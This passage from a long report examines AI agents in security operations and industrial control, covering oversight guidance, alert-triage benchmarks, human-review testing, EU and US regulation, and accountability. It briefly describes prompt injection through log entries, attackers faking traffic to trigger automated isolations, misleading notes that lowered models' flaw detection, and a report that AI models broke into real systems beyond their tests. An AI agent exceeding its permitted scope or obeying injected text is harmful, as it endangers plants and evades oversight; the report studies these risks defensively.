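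The December 2025 guidance for OT from CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and their partners distinguishes passive AI, which makes recommendations, from active AI, which directly influences control. A company can put a passive system's recommendations through the process it already uses to approve engineering changes. The agencies urge more caution with active systems, because a problem can escalate before operators know about it.

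When AI updates control logic, they suggest adding points where a person must step in. A safety threshold, a reading from another sensor or a change in the plant's state could trigger them. At the water utility, for example, software might adjust the chlorine dose within a narrow band but need the operator's approval to go outside it, or to continue when a second analyser gives a conflicting reading.

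The agencies also prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI, ideally through one-way links, and the AI has no lasting connection back in. This stops intruders from using the AI as a route into the plant. But security software that can only receive data from the plant cannot isolate a controller. A company that follows this advice strictly has therefore largely ruled out autonomous response in its OT, and a person inside the plant will have to act on alerts.

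Companies should also be able to operate without the AI. The guidance recommends deciding in advance how poor the AI's performance must be before the plant reverts to conventional automation or manual control, and writing down how to bypass or replace the AI. Contracts should let the company switch off AI features that vendors build into equipment. Logs should record the AI's inputs and outputs with their times, and identify the AI separately so that investigators can tell its actions from those of a person or an ordinary machine.

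CISA warns against using language models for safety decisions because they are unreliable and tend to invent plausible but false information. The agencies encourage companies to ask for clear documentation of how an AI reached its output. But they note that explanation tools were built to help AI developers, and they leave open whether these tools are good enough for OT. A company should therefore not replace an approval step with an explanation panel.

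The guidance is voluntary, and its contributors include companies that sell security products, such as Darktrace, Fortinet and Nozomi Networks. Its main example is a system that predicts generator failures, so applying the guidance to attack response takes some interpretation. The guidance describes how to test the AI, first on test equipment and later with real hardware outside production, but not how to test whether the people overseeing the AI catch its mistakes.

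*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, later guidance on AI agents in general, came out on 1 May 2026. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote it with five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. TechInformed reports that it warns against giving agents broad access and advises starting with low-risk tasks. It also suggests that companies consider reducing or eliminating low-value repetitive work before giving it to an agent. In a SOC, that could mean fixing a rule that raises thousands of benign triggers instead of paying for an agent to close them.

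In August 2026, the central recommendation from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs, from making suggestions to acting on live systems with little oversight, according to DIGIT. CIR Magazine reports that the agency also wants organisations to have an emergency shutdown for agents, restrict what they can reach and log what they do. In a plant, the shutdown should stop the agent but leave the industrial process running.

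### The case for autonomy

Supporters of autonomy mainly point to the speed of attacks. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, compromised the network without human help in every completed run (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026), and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026).

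AI can also attack simulated industrial systems. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial control system test, in three of ten attempts.

The Zero Energy tests ran with no security team watching and the models' safeguards off, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A SOC that detected the five-hour intrusion in its first hour would have more than four hours left to get approval, so the result is a better argument for quick detection and night staffing than for removing the approver. Speed matters more in the last step of an attack, when an intruder who already has access can start encrypting servers or send a harmful command to a controller within minutes. Cheap agents also let attackers try this at many companies at once.

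Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency says these attacks exploit no new weaknesses. Fixing known weaknesses would therefore prevent some of them without anyone having to approve an emergency response.

The other main argument for letting AI act without approval is staffing. The HSE had nobody watching its antivirus alerts around the clock, and even a well-staffed SOC cannot investigate every alert. An approval rule helps little when nobody is available to approve. Computer Weekly reports that Britain's plans for national cyber defence include agents that find and fix weaknesses "without necessarily needing human intervention". Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, likewise argues for letting AI detect and remedy threats at machine speed. But finding a weakness in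 an office server is much safer to automate than disconnecting a working controller.

### The case for approval

Defenders have more to lose from a mistake than attackers do. An attacker whose software crashes a server can try another, but a water utility still has to deliver water. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a similar warning from Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. According to the summary of Chismon's own NCSC post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, defenders can still do much to benefit from AI.

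An intruder can also turn automatic responses against the company. If software isolates a controller whenever it detects certain traffic, anyone who can fake that traffic can cause an outage without reaching the controller. An intruder might also hide instructions in a log entry that a language model will read, which is called prompt injection. A company can limit the damage by capping how many machines the software may isolate in an hour and by listing equipment the software must never act on.

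Agents sometimes go beyond the systems they are supposed to work on. Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, while companies were testing their models' hacking skills, models from four developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) got into real systems, mostly by simple methods such as using exposed passwords. These tests of attack skills are weak evidence of how often a defensive agent would do the same, but they suggest that a company should restrict an agent's permissions technically rather than rely on written instructions.

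Human approval can fail too, because people who see the AI's verdict may simply accept it, as many analysts did in the Microsoft phishing trial. Supporters of autonomy can fairly question what approval adds if the approver rarely catches an error.

Letting the software take a small first step would resolve much of the disagreement. It could immediately close the contractor's remote session for thirty minutes and ask the operator whether to isolate the workstation. The contractor would lose half an hour if the alert was false, and the operator would gain time to check the chlorine before deciding on anything more drastic if it was real. This works only when the first step interrupts the attack, which it would not do if the intruder had already changed the controller's program.

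### How well do AI agents triage alerts?

Closing alerts is the task companies are most likely to hand over to agents, so agents' accuracy matters most there. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested an agent from Amazon Web Services, where they work. They replayed variations of 129 patterns from real incidents in test cloud accounts, producing 475 attacks and 319 harmless cases that looked suspicious.

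The agent recognised 97.1% of the attacks, missing 14, and correctly rejected 73.4% of the harmless cases. Begimher and colleagues estimate from SOC records that second-tier analysts working under time pressure detect 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alerts. The comparison is rough because the analysts did not judge the same cases.

The reported rejection rate may also be too high. The paper's overall total shows 85 harmless cases wrongly escalated by the agent, but its results for the four attack categories imply about 100, which would lower the rate to 69%. The agent did worst on alerts about malicious files, rejecting fewer than half of the harmless cases. The cloud logs it used do not record what happens inside a machine.

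Attacks made up 60% of the cases, far more than in a real SOC. If only one alert in 1,000 were an attack, an agent with the same overall rates would escalate about 267 of every 1,000 alerts, and only about one of those would be an attack. Analysts would have nearly three-quarters fewer alerts to review, but almost all of the remaining alerts would still be false.

The agent's investigations could also be incomplete even when its verdict was correct. On real attacks, it found 41.9% of the additional facts that experts thought an investigation should uncover. That figure may be too high, because it equals the result for the best of four categories, and the other three ranged from 18% to 36%. Someone deciding how much of a network to disconnect would need many of the missing facts.

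*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, October 2026) found much worse results. The study replayed four days of recorded activity from a test network and gave agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of them caused by an attack. The agents had to search the logs themselves before closing or escalating each alert. All used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, but organised the work in five different ways, such as making a few searches and answering at once, searching step by step, or reviewing their own answer. The best of the five missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%.

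Many of the missed attacks followed searches that found nothing. The table shows how often three of the approaches dismissed attack alerts.

| Approach | Dismissed when a search returned records | Dismissed when no search did |
|---|---|---|
| A few searches, then an answer | 27.6% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step searching | 30.3% | 98.6% |
| Reviewing its own answer | 37.6% | 96.2% |

An empty search result may mean that nothing happened, or that the agent searched for the wrong name, looked at the wrong hour or queried a log that does not exist. The agents often treated an empty result as a reason to close the alert. Four of the five approaches also retrieved less evidence before closing an alert than before escalating it, even though nobody reviews closed alerts.

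This failure could be worse in OT, where sensors and controllers often keep few useful security logs. A search for activity on the chlorine controller might return nothing even if an intruder had used it.

The 40% figure is not a reliable estimate for other SOCs, because two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Software that escalated every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false positives, outperforming every agent in the study. Newer models may also search better. Neither study included data from a physical process.

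### Is a second AI an independent check?

In the study by Tsegai and colleagues, asking an agent to review its own work made its verdicts less accurate overall. One self-review method corrected 16 verdicts but overturned 79 correct ones. Another, in which the agent wrote and answered its own checking questions, corrected 25 and overturned 132.

The researchers then built a system with separate roles. An investigator gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. A challenger sees the verdict and the evidence, but not the investigator's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. A judge makes the final decision or asks for more evidence, and needs stronger grounds to close an alert than to escalate it. This system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

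The results suggest that the second and third AI did not produce that improvement. All 31 times the judge overruled the investigator, it correctly closed a harmless alert that the investigator would have escalated. It never reversed the investigator's dismissal of a real attack. A smaller test on 300 alerts showed the same pattern. The counts are calculated from the published rates.

| Roles in use | Attack alerts caught, of 54 | Harmless alerts escalated, of 246 |
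|---|---|---|
| Investigator alone | 50 | 5 |
| Investigator and challenger | 51 | 9 |
| Investigator and judge | 52 | 4 |
| All three | 50 | 1 |

The investigator alone caught as many attacks as the full system, so most of the gain in catching attacks seems to come from how it investigated, including its instruction to treat an empty search as inconclusive. The other roles mainly reduced false positives. The differences in attacks caught are too small to support firm conclusions.

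Two checkers are independent if one is no more likely to miss an attack when the other has missed it. If each misses 10% of attacks and they are independent, both will miss only 1% of attacks. The five original approaches were far from independent. All five missed 26 of the 225 attack alerts, while their individual miss rates imply that independent errors would have led all five to miss at most about nine. They shared a model, a set of search tools and the same logs, and some attacks were probably also harder to recognise than others.

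A separate reviewer can also fail when it relies on the same evidence as the roles it reviews. In a second test scenario, the three-role system missed one attack because the investigator's search had retrieved only the original alert, and all three roles accepted that incomplete evidence.

*Trusting the Tool* gives another reason for doubt. In its experiments, language models received computer code to check for security flaws, along with notes from an analysis program, some of them false. False assurances that a safety check existed lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False warnings that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. Instructions to be sceptical did not reliably help. Checking each note in a separate step raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points, but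 another model's gain was smaller and could have been due to chance.

That study concerned code, but the same pattern would be dangerous in a SOC. A second model that reads the first one's summary, "routine contractor maintenance", may accept it when a check is most needed. A second AI is more useful if it runs its own searches without seeing the first verdict and uses different data, such as process readings when the first used network logs. Even then, a company should measure how many of the first AI's misses the second one catches before letting it replace a person.

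### Testing people with wrong verdicts

A company can test whether its analysts catch the AI's errors by adding alerts with wrong verdicts to their normal queue. It takes past alerts whose causes it knows, relabels some attacks as harmless and some harmless events as attacks, and attaches plausible reasons. Someone outside the shift keeps a list of the planted alerts and makes sure that none can trigger a real response. Tests involving actions on industrial equipment, such as isolating a controller, are safer in a simulator.

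A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often analysts catch the AI's mistakes. If they catch 12 of 20 attacks that the AI has wrongly called harmless, their true catch rate could be from about 39% to 78%. For a better estimate, a SOC could plant a few such alerts each week and combine the results over a year. Planting them rarely also makes the test more realistic, because analysts who expect a trap will look harder than usual.

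Many companies could more easily track how often people override the AI, but the overall rate means little. In a hypothetical example, two teams each review 1,000 verdicts, 50 of which are wrong.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong verdicts overruled, of 50 | 40 | 5 |
| Right verdicts overruled, of 950 | 60 | 95 |

Team A overrules 80% of the wrong verdicts and 6% of the right ones. Team B overrules 10% of each, so it would do just as well by choosing which verdicts to overrule at random. A manager who saw only that both teams overrule 10% of verdicts overall would think they were equally careful.

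Even Team A makes more mistakes than the AI alone, 70 against 50, because it corrects 40 wrong verdicts but overturns 60 right ones. That is still worthwhile if most of the 40 were missed attacks and most of the 60 only led to needless investigations, so the company should also split the figures by type of error. It can count only planted alerts and thoroughly investigated cases, because it won't know which verdicts were right in the others.

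### Sampling closed alerts

Planted alerts test the people, but the company also needs to know what the whole system misses. It can investigate a random sample of closed alerts, ideally with reviewers who cannot see the AI's verdict.

Suppose that a SOC closes 50,000 alerts in a year, samples 300 of them and finds no missed attack. If 1% of all the closures were mistakes, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The sample therefore rules out error rates above roughly 1% at 95% confidence, but not rates just below that, which would mean almost 500 attack alerts closed by mistake.

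When a sample contains no missed attacks, the limit is roughly three divided by the sample size. To lower the limit to 0.1%, or 50 alerts in 50,000, the SOC would have to check about 3,000 closures and find no missed attacks. At 20 minutes each, that would take 1,000 hours instead of 100.

The result is the share of closures that were attacks, which is easy to confuse with the share of attacks that were closed. If the AI closed 500 attack alerts and escalated another 500, its recall would be only 50%, even though 99% of its closures could be correct. The 500 closed alerts might come from 500 intrusions or from one, so reviewers should also check whether the SOC caught the same intrusion through another alert.

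Targeted checks can find mistakes sooner. In the study by Tsegai and colleagues, 18% of the alerts that agents closed after finding no records were attacks, compared with roughly 9% of the other alerts they closed. A SOC could review more of the alerts closed after agents found no records, as well as every closed alert about a controller. It should keep these checks separate from the random sample, since mixing them would distort the estimate for the whole queue.

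None of this finds attacks that never raised an alert. To test for those, the company needs staged attacks, in which a hired team imitates an intruder and records each step. The SOC can then compare that record with what it noticed.

### Drills and skill loss

Oversight gets weaker if people lose the skills it depends on. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI may leave OT staff without the manual skills they need when the AI fails, and that they may misread its output or be unable to fix it. Something similar could happen in a SOC, where analysts have usually learned what normal activity looks like by working through routine alerts. If software closes those alerts, new analysts will see mostly difficult cases and have less experience to judge them by.

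The agencies say that keeping people involved in decisions helps maintain their training. That is plausible when an operator has to work out what the plant is doing, but repeatedly pressing "approve" gives very little practice. CISA recommends teaching staff how to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature and voltage readings or their own senses, and what to do when the output is wrong.

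Drills show whether staff still have the skills. A SOC can turn off the AI for a shift, plant known attacks in the queue and compare the results with a normal shift and with the previous year's drill. Control-room staff can practise in a simulator in which the AI gives false readings or stops working. The company should time how long staff take to notice the fault, how long they take to return to conventional control, and how long they can keep the process stable by hand. Few plants in SANS's 2026 survey could keep it stable by hand for more than two days.

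The approval step also needs a drill. Someone can call the on-duty operator at two in the morning with a simulated request to isolate a controller, and record how long it takes to reach a person with the authority and information needed to decide. If that takes forty minutes and the attack would take ten, the attack would be over before anyone could approve a response. The company would then have to give the night shift the authority to decide, or let the software take a smaller step that staff can easily undo.

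## What human oversight do laws and regulators require?

None of the main EU, US or British rules on infrastructure security requires a person's approval before software blocks a connection or isolates a controller. The EU's AI Act comes closest, but its oversight duties start in December 2027 and probably will not cover most security tools. The other binding rules require companies to manage cyber risk and report incidents, but mostly let them decide what role a person plays.

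### When infrastructure AI is high-risk

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Most high-risk uses in infrastructure fall under Annex III. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, the list includes AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not mention oil pipelines, so a European equivalent of Colonial Pipeline would fall outside it. It also does not mention hospital networks like the HSE's, although it covers some medical uses, such as prioritising emergency patients.

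These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Suppliers who follow such a standard are presumed to comply with the Act, but no such standard yet specifies what counts as adequate human oversight.

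A supplier that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline can also keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make such systems comply, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. A private plant could therefore run a detector bought in 2027 for many years without any of the duties that apply to high-risk systems. Retraining the detector might count as a significant change, which could discourage the plant from correcting drift.

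*Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, explains how the Commission reads the list in Annex III. McCann FitzGerald says that under the draft, for a system to be high-risk, the company using it must also be a "critical entity", meaning one that its government has designated under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive. If two water companies ran identical detectors but only one was designated, only that company would have high-risk duties. The entry in Annex III does not state this condition, and a court could disagree with it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

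### The exception for cybersecurity

A security tool's classification depends on whether it counts as a "safety component". Under the definition as amended in 2026, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. It also qualifies if its failure or malfunction would endanger them. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that this second test can cover systems that seem unrelated to safety.

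Recital 55, part of the Act's introductory explanation, narrows this for infrastructure. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, on ai-act-law.eu, describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property, and says that components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify. Courts use recitals to interpret EU law, but a recital cannot override an article. Lawmakers rewrote the definition of a safety component in 2026 without adding this exception, so it is less certain to cover a tool whose failure would plainly endanger people.

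The exception makes most sense for office networks, where a failed detector does not by itself injure anyone. It is harder to defend for a chlorine controller, where a missed attack is also a missed safety hazard.

The Commission's page *Critical Infrastructure*, based on the draft guidelines, classifies an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water system as high-risk. But an AI tool that watches a power grid's communication networks and alerts security staff is not high-risk, because it serves only cybersecurity and works independently of the OT that controls the grid.

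The examples about process data are harder to reconcile, because the same product could count as high-risk under one and not under another. A tool that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if its purpose is to support decisions about load, stability or shutdown, but not if its purpose is to let an operator check the anomalies.

The Commission argues that a wrong warning from a tool that predicts outages does not create an outage. This argument covers only the direct effect of false warnings. An operator who trusts the tool may miss a real problem when the tool gives no warning, or respond to a false warning with a needless shutdown.

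### Two detectors at the water utility

Suppose the fictional water utility is a designated critical entity and buys a new model of detector in 2028. The detector scores commands to the plant's controllers and sends alerts to the SOC, but cannot act on them. Its supplier sells it only as an intrusion detector. It closely resembles the grid-monitoring example, so it is almost certainly not high-risk. Article 14, the Act's rule on human oversight, would then not apply, even though an analyst might close the chlorine alert because the detector gave it a low score.

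The answer could change even if the algorithm stayed the same. If the detector also used readings from the chlorine analyser, and the supplier marketed it as a way to warn operators of unsafe water, its purpose would no longer be solely cybersecurity and it would be much more like the pressure sensor.

If the detector can also trip the dosing pump when its score passes a threshold, the supplier could argue that the detector still serves only cybersecurity and that the plant's separate safety systems continue to work. The Commission accepts a similar argument about independent safety systems for a tool that predicts when gas pipelines need maintenance.

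The case for calling this version high-risk seems stronger. The detector trips the pump to keep overdosed water from reaching customers, which is a safety function. A malfunction could endanger health, because a mistaken trip could send out water with too little disinfectant. The detector also no longer works independently of the OT. But none of the Commission's examples is a cybersecurity tool that acts on a physical process, so a supplier cannot be sure of the classification until regulators or a court decide.

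The utility could also make an alert-only detector high-risk by connecting it to a playbook of its own that trips the pump. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the supplier's duties. A small change by its engineers could therefore make the utility responsible for the detector's design documents and testing as well as its use.

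A detector outside Annex III can still be high-risk if it is part of a product that EU safety law regulates, such as a medical device. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026) says the draft guidelines treat AI used for cybersecurity as potentially falling under this rule. The high-risk duties for such products apply from August 2028. For machinery, which includes many pumps, the 2026 amendment leaves the detailed requirements to the EU's separate machinery regulation.

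### What the overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the oversight rule, requires suppliers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, with measures that suit its risks and autonomy. The table applies the five abilities the article lists to the pump-tripping detector.

| The overseer must be able to | At the water utility | What the article leaves open |
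|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it | Know that the detector struggles with new attacks and during maintenance | How often the overseer must notice an error |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Know that people tend to accept a "harmless" verdict | Whether awareness changes decisions |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 0.9 is a probability | Which explanation to show |
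| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Restart the pump after a false trip | Whether anyone must approve the trip first |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Disconnect the detector from the pump | Which state is safe for the plant |

Article 14 does not generally require a human in the loop. An operator who can restart a pump after the system trips it can "reverse" the output, so if the risk were low enough, the article could allow the system to act unless a person vetoes the action, or even to act and notify a person. It requires confirmation before action only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where two people normally have to verify a match first. No such rule covers tripping a pump, although a mistake could affect a whole town.

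The provision on automation bias is also weak. It requires that overseers be enabled "to remain aware" of the tendency, but Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevented it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the Act's version of automation bias as overtrust in AI outputs. That description is a better fit for an analyst who accepts a wrong verdict than for one who never looks at events the AI did not flag. A supplier might try to satisfy the wording with a warning in the manual. Testing whether analysts catch deliberately planted wrong verdicts would give much better evidence that oversight works, but Article 14 does not require it.

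The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. They must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", as well as support. The oversight duty is probably the most useful demand in the Act for the water utility. An operator who sees that the detector is wrong but must wait for a manager before overruling it lacks the necessary authority.

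A deployer must suspend use of the system and tell the supplier and the authorities if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a serious risk. A plant can suspend use safely only if it can run without the AI. Deployers must also keep any system logs they control for at least six months, and tell affected workers before using the system at work.

Users of ordinary alert-only tools already have one much lighter duty under Article 4, which requires any organisation using AI professionally to support its staff's "AI literacy". The 2026 amendment states that organisations don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

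### Duties to manage risk

The EU's NIS2 directive (2022/2555) fills many of the gaps that the AI Act leaves. It covers cybersecurity at medium-sized and large organisations, whether or not they use AI, in sectors such as energy (including oil pipelines), transport, health (including hospitals) and drinking water. Member states had to pass national laws implementing it by October 2024, but many were late.

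Article 20 of NIS2 gives the main duties to a company's management body, usually its board. The board must approve the company's measures for managing cyber risk, oversee how staff carry them out, and take training. Governments must make it possible to hold board members liable for breaches of the rules. A decision to let software isolate controllers seems important enough to put to the board, but NIS2 doesn't explicitly require this.

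Article 21 lists what the measures must cover, including incident handling, business continuity, suppliers' security and ways to assess whether the measures work. Measuring how many attacks the AI dismisses would be a sensible way to assess this, but the article leaves the choice of method to the company and its regulator. It does not require a person to review alerts, and one of the directive's recitals encourages using AI to detect attacks.

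The US has detailed mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. Penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day.

Three of these standards concern alerts. CIP-015, which the commission approved in June 2025, requires companies to monitor traffic inside the protected networks of their more important systems, detect anomalies and evaluate them to decide what to do. It does not require a person to do the evaluation. Control centres have until October 2028 to comply, and other covered sites have until October 2030.

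CIP-007 requires companies to review a summary or sample of logged events from their most important systems at least every 15 days to look for undetected incidents. This resembles checking a sample of the alerts an AI has closed, but the company chooses the sample, and the standard does not require it to estimate how many attacks it is missing.

CIP-008 requires an incident response plan that assigns roles and explains how to classify incidents. Companies must test the plan at least every 15 months. A company could use that test to see whether its night shift can approve a response in time, but a tabletop discussion can also satisfy the standard.

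American water utilities have no equivalent requirement. A 2018 federal law requires those serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to electronic systems, and to prepare emergency plans. It does not require them to monitor their control networks or to have a person check what an AI detector finds.

Britain's Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require operators of essential services to take appropriate and proportionate security measures. The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to update them. As introduced, the bill extends security duties to larger companies that manage other organisations' IT, probably including many outsourced SOCs. Companies often depend on outside providers to assess alerts, as the HSE and its hospitals did. The bill as introduced does not require a person to approve an automated response.

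### Reporting deadlines

These rules affect the person reviewing an alert most directly through their reporting deadlines, because that person's judgement often starts the clock.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Becoming aware of a significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month after that notice |
| CIP-008 | Determining that a reportable incident has occurred | One hour |
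| CIP-008 | Determining that someone tried to compromise a covered system | End of the next day |
| UK regulations of 2018 | Becoming aware of a reportable incident | 72 hours |
| CIRCIA, once its rule takes effect | Reasonably believing that a covered incident has occurred | 72 hours |
| CIRCIA, once its rule takes effect | Paying a ransom | 24 hours |

Under NIS2, an incident is significant if it has caused or could cause severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable harm to others. The company must state in its early warning whether it suspects a malicious act. An operator who finds a high chlorine level but can't tell whether a fault or an attack caused it may therefore have to report a suspicion. The British bill, as introduced, would require a similar first notice within 24 hours.

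Under a 2024 EU regulation on NIS2, which applies to cloud companies and outsourced security providers among others, the reporting deadline starts to run when an initial assessment gives reasonable certainty that a significant incident has occurred. An unreviewed alert therefore does not necessarily make a company "aware". If that test had applied to the HSE in 2021, the deadline might not have started to run until the ransomware was executed on 14 May, because staff had misread every earlier warning. Poor triage, or software that closes a real alert, can postpone the deadline, but a regulator could still penalise the company for failing to assess its alerts promptly.

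CIRCIA, the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, became law in 2022, but companies do not have to meet its reporting deadlines until a final rule from CISA takes effect. In its 2024 proposal, CISA said that deciding whether an incident was reportable should usually take hours, not days. A lapse in government funding postponed public meetings planned for March and April 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026). CISA held them in June, and Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reported a new target of September. The rule was still unfinished on 4 September, according to Fein, Skeath and Leslie's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026).

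The AI Act will also require reports about the AI itself. A deployer that identifies a serious incident involving a high-risk system must tell the supplier immediately, and then the authorities. If the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, Article 73 requires the official report within two days. Mondaq's *The European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance for Serious AI Incidents* notes that one event can trigger duties under several EU laws, though the Act is meant to limit the overlap. A false trip of the dosing pump might therefore need a report even without an attacker.

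### Voluntary frameworks

Voluntary guidance covers AI and human judgement in more detail than the binding US rules do. Besides the December 2025 guidance for OT, the main US document on responsibility for AI is the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, which the Department of Homeland Security published in November 2024. It divides responsibilities among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure companies, civil society and government. It recommends that infrastructure companies secure the AI they use, monitor its performance and be open about using it.

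The framework was never binding, so no regulator can fine a company for ignoring it. It has also lost much of its political support. In January 2025 the Trump administration revoked the executive order behind the advisory board that had helped write it, and the department dismissed the members of its advisory committees. Companies can still use the framework to divide tasks in contracts with suppliers.

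The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a general framework for managing AI risk, and in April 2026 it published a concept note outlining what a version for critical infrastructure might contain. In December 2025 NIST also published a preliminary draft on AI and cybersecurity, which covers the use of AI in cyber defence and the protection of AI systems. Both are voluntary, although a regulator or customer could later write parts of them into a rule or contract.

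### What falls to the person reviewing an alert

If a detector only raises alerts, these rules do not require the analyst to spend a minimum time on a review, check particular evidence or get a second opinion before closing an alert. The analyst's clearest legal role is to help decide whether an event is reportable and when the company knew about it, so it is worth recording when and why the analyst closed an alert, including any remaining doubt.

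From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require the deployer of a high-risk system to give its human overseer the training and authority to overrule the AI. The supplier will have to make overruling it possible. These duties fall on the two companies, and the Act does not make the overseer personally responsible for catching every error.

Elsewhere, the company decides how much human review its risks justify. It could probably formally comply with most of these rules even if its analysts, like those in the Microsoft trial, missed nearly half of the attacks that the AI labels harmless. The NIS2 duty to assess whether security measures work gives European regulators their best current opportunity to ask for that miss rate, because it already applies, whether or not the detector is a safety component.

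## Who is accountable when an automated decision is wrong?

A company can comply with all these rules and still make an automated decision that harms someone. Accountability for that decision can mean explaining it, taking the blame, paying for the damage or fixing the fault, and different people may be responsible for each. After a needless shutdown, the vendor's engineers may be the only people who can explain the detector's score. An insurer may pay, a contractor may have to rewrite a firewall rule, and managers may blame the analyst who clicked "approve".

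Someone may owe compensation even when nobody deserves blame. For example, the law can make a manufacturer compensate people hurt by a defective product, even if nobody at the company was careless.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does. People are responsible for a machine's actions only if they know enough about how it will behave and can control it. But a learning system's behaviour depends on its data and experience as well as its design, so neither its maker nor its user can fully predict it. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of their actions.

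If a hand-written rule isolates a controller, investigators can find out who wrote it and why. A learned detector may isolate the controller because of a combination of traffic features that nobody chose. The argument that this makes it harder to hold someone accountable is strongest for software that keeps learning while in use. But many security detectors change only when the vendor retrains them, which gives someone a chance to test each version.

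Critics reply that people are responsible for the decision to deploy the system. A utility can know that there will be errors without predicting any particular one. If it lets the detector from the earlier example, with a precision of 0.9%, isolate controllers automatically, it can work out in advance that about 99% of the isolations will be needless. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), Deborah Johnson similarly argued that any gap in responsibility would result from people's choices about how to design and manage the technology, not from the technology itself.

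This reply only partly closes the gap. A company can measure a risk properly, take it for good reasons and still be unlucky, in which case it may owe compensation without deserving blame. Many people also contribute to a deployment decision, and each can say that someone else made the important choice.

Responsibility can also come from the power to change or stop a system once it is running. If a vendor learns that its detector mistakes controller maintenance for attacks, and could correct this in a day, it is more to blame for the tenth wrong isolation than for the first. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed that systems be designed so that investigators can trace any outcome to at least one person who understood what the system could do and accepted responsibility for its effects.

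### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish described how people blame the human operator of an automated system for failures the operator had little control over. Elish compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers rather than the person using it.

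One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators took a light on the control panel to mean that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Many people blamed the operators, even though someone else had designed the display that misled them.

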